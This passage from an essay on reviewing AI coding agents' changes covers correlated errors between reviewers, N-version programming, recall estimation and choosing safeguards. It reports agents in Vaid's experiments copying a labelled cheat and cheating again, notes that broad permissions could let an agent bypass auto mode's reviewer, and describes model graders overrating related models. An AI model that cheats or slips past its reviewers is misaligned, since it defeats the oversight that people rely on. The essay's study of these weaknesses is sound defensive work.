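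Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of the commands, and auto mode and people together caught 89.6%. The gain was small mostly because people caught so few commands; even 16 extra catches would have brought the total only to 90.5%. The dependence between the two checks reduced the gain further.

Reviewers don't have to influence each other for this to happen. Suppose half of all faults are easy, so that each reviewer catches 95% of them, and the other half are hard, so that each catches 45%. Each reviewer's recall is 70%. Multiplying the miss rates predicts that both miss 9% of the faults, but the true figure is

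(0.05 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.55) / 2 ≈ 15%

Both reviewers are mostly missing hard faults, and a fault that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

A second check can still add a lot if it is good and catches different bugs. In CRBugBench, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merge, the best model caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%. If the two reviews were independent, the combined figure would have been 86%, so they overlapped more than expected by chance, but human review still added ten points to the model's result. People were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain and worse at catching severe bugs. The 82.1% figure assumes that neither side saw the other's comments, and it excludes bugs that nobody has found.

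### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the system runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The argument for it assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

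Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 inputs their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students hadn't discussed the work, and programs from different universities shared faults.

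In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems running 23 models produced 48 usable programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model, the company or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

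Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at overruling one bad program. Voting helped much less with shared faults. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group failed 419 times.

Language models also share mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports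 the same trend. These were mostly tests of knowledge, so the exact rates may not apply to code review. But the eight model reviewers that all missed the same 23 security flaws suggest that models share mistakes there too.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. Each grader overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and the effect was stronger when both models came from the same company. A team whose agent and reviewer are the same model, or closely related models, should expect a similar bias.

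A majority vote is a poor way to combine model reviewers. On a set of legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. In a review, unlike an exam, a person can check a finding that only one reviewer raises, so it makes more sense to investigate every serious finding than to let the other reviewers outvote it. This produces more false alarms, since two reviewers that each wrongly flag 10% of sound changes will together flag up to 20%.

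Adding models can also be an expensive way to improve recall. Yang, He and colleagues found that using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers work out how backup parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on luck to make the backups different. An approver can choose a second check in the same way, by asking what the first could not have detected. For the web shop, having a second model read the same repository would probably reveal no more about the accountant's spreadsheet than the first did, but a message to the accountant would settle the matter.

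### Measuring a team's own review

All of these calculations need a figure for recall, and a figure taken from someone else's benchmark may be quite inaccurate. Two old methods let a team estimate its own recall.

In fault seeding, a team plants known faults and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the team plants 20 faults in a batch of changes, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with 35 real faults. Their estimated recall is 14 / 20 = 70%. If they caught the same share of the real faults, there were 35 / 0.7 = 50 real faults in total, and 15 of them remain.

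Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate of recall. The true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, which would leave between 6 and 38 real faults undetected. A hundred planted faults would narrow the margin of error to about nine percentage points either way.

The weak assumption is that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. Experience with planted flaws shows that this depends heavily on who chooses them. If the reviewers in the example catch only half the real faults, 35 remain instead of 15. One remedy is to reuse real bugs from the project's past by giving the reviewer the change that introduced each one, although this leaves out bugs that nobody ever noticed. Yang, He and colleagues recommend that teams build such a benchmark and repeat the measurement as models change.

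Planted faults must also never reach the live system, so a team should plant them only in copies of changes and make sure its deployment system will reject those copies.

The other method, capture-recapture, comes from biology and needs no planted faults. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In code review, two people review the same code separately. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's faults, so we guess that they found half of all faults:

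total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

This relies on the two reviewers missing faults independently, which is just what tends not to happen. The permission study allows a direct test, because we know that there were 1,053 dangerous commands. Somebody who knew only what people and auto mode had caught would estimate

937 × 143 / 137 ≈ 978

The two reviewers had caught 943 commands between them, so the method would give an estimate of about 35 missed commands, but the real number was 110. When both reviewers find the easy faults, their lists overlap heavily and few faults seem to remain. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one reviewer looks only at security and the other only at arithmetic. For two reviewers with the same task, it's safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

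### Choosing what to do

Whether a remaining risk of 0.6% is acceptable depends on the harm the error would do. Suppose dropping the wrong column would cause the web shop 400 hours of repairs and lost business. The expected loss after one clean review is 0.63% × 400 ≈ 2.5 hours. A second review, equally good and completely independent, would cut this to about 0.8 hours. A fresh backup that the shop has practised restoring might reduce the harm from 400 hours to 10, and the expected loss after one review to about four minutes. These figures are invented, but where a backup is possible, it will often reduce the expected loss more than another review would.

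Approval makes sense once further checks would prevent too little harm to justify the effort. That point comes sooner for small, simple changes, so Yang, He and colleagues advise teams to scale automated and human review to the complexity of the change. They also advise giving AI reviewers knowledge about the repository, especially in large private projects.

Some requests are better refused by rule, so that nobody has to weigh them in a hurry. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can also prohibit other actions.

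Refusing a piece of work doesn't always stop other agents from copying it when they share a record of their work. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Clearing the record may come too late, because 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record before. Vaid didn't test remedies, but it seems sensible to keep refused work away from other agents and to give the next attempt to an agent that hasn't seen it.

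Returning a change for a smaller or simpler version helps both kinds of reviewer. Yang, He and colleagues cite studies of human review in which larger changes drew a smaller share of useful comments and changes with several purposes were harder to review, and their models had the same difficulties. But there should be a limit on how many times an agent can try again. If every new version contained a new serious fault, and the reviewer caught each with a probability of 72%, the chance that one would get through within three attempts is

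1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

After a second or third failure, a person should find out why the agent keeps getting it wrong.

No number of clean reviews can provide enough assurance for the infusion pump. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no statistical method can establish the reliability such software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at that level of reliability. This is a good reason to demand a proof for the routine that converts the dose into motor speed, though the rest of the pump's software may not need one. Knight and Leveson expected cost to limit duplicate programs to a system's most critical functions, and the same reasoning applies to proofs.

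Narrowing permissions limits the damage from a fault that every check has missed. A database account that can alter only the customers table would stop a bad migration from changing the orders table. Auto mode similarly ignores standing permissions that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the reviewer. These permissions stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode, so somebody has to delete them.

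An approver can also go ahead with everything except the step that can't be undone. Safety engineers have long built systems to stop when their checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control, and backup procedures allowed the flight to continue safely. An approver can likewise treat an unresolved disagreement between reviewers as a reason to wait.

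The web shop can release the code that no longer uses the customer field and leave the column in the database. It could then rename the column, which it can reverse in seconds, and wait until after the end of the month before deleting anything. The monthly copy for the accountant's spreadsheet would fail while the data was still there. Waiting without renaming the column wouldn't reveal the spreadsheet, because the copy would keep working.
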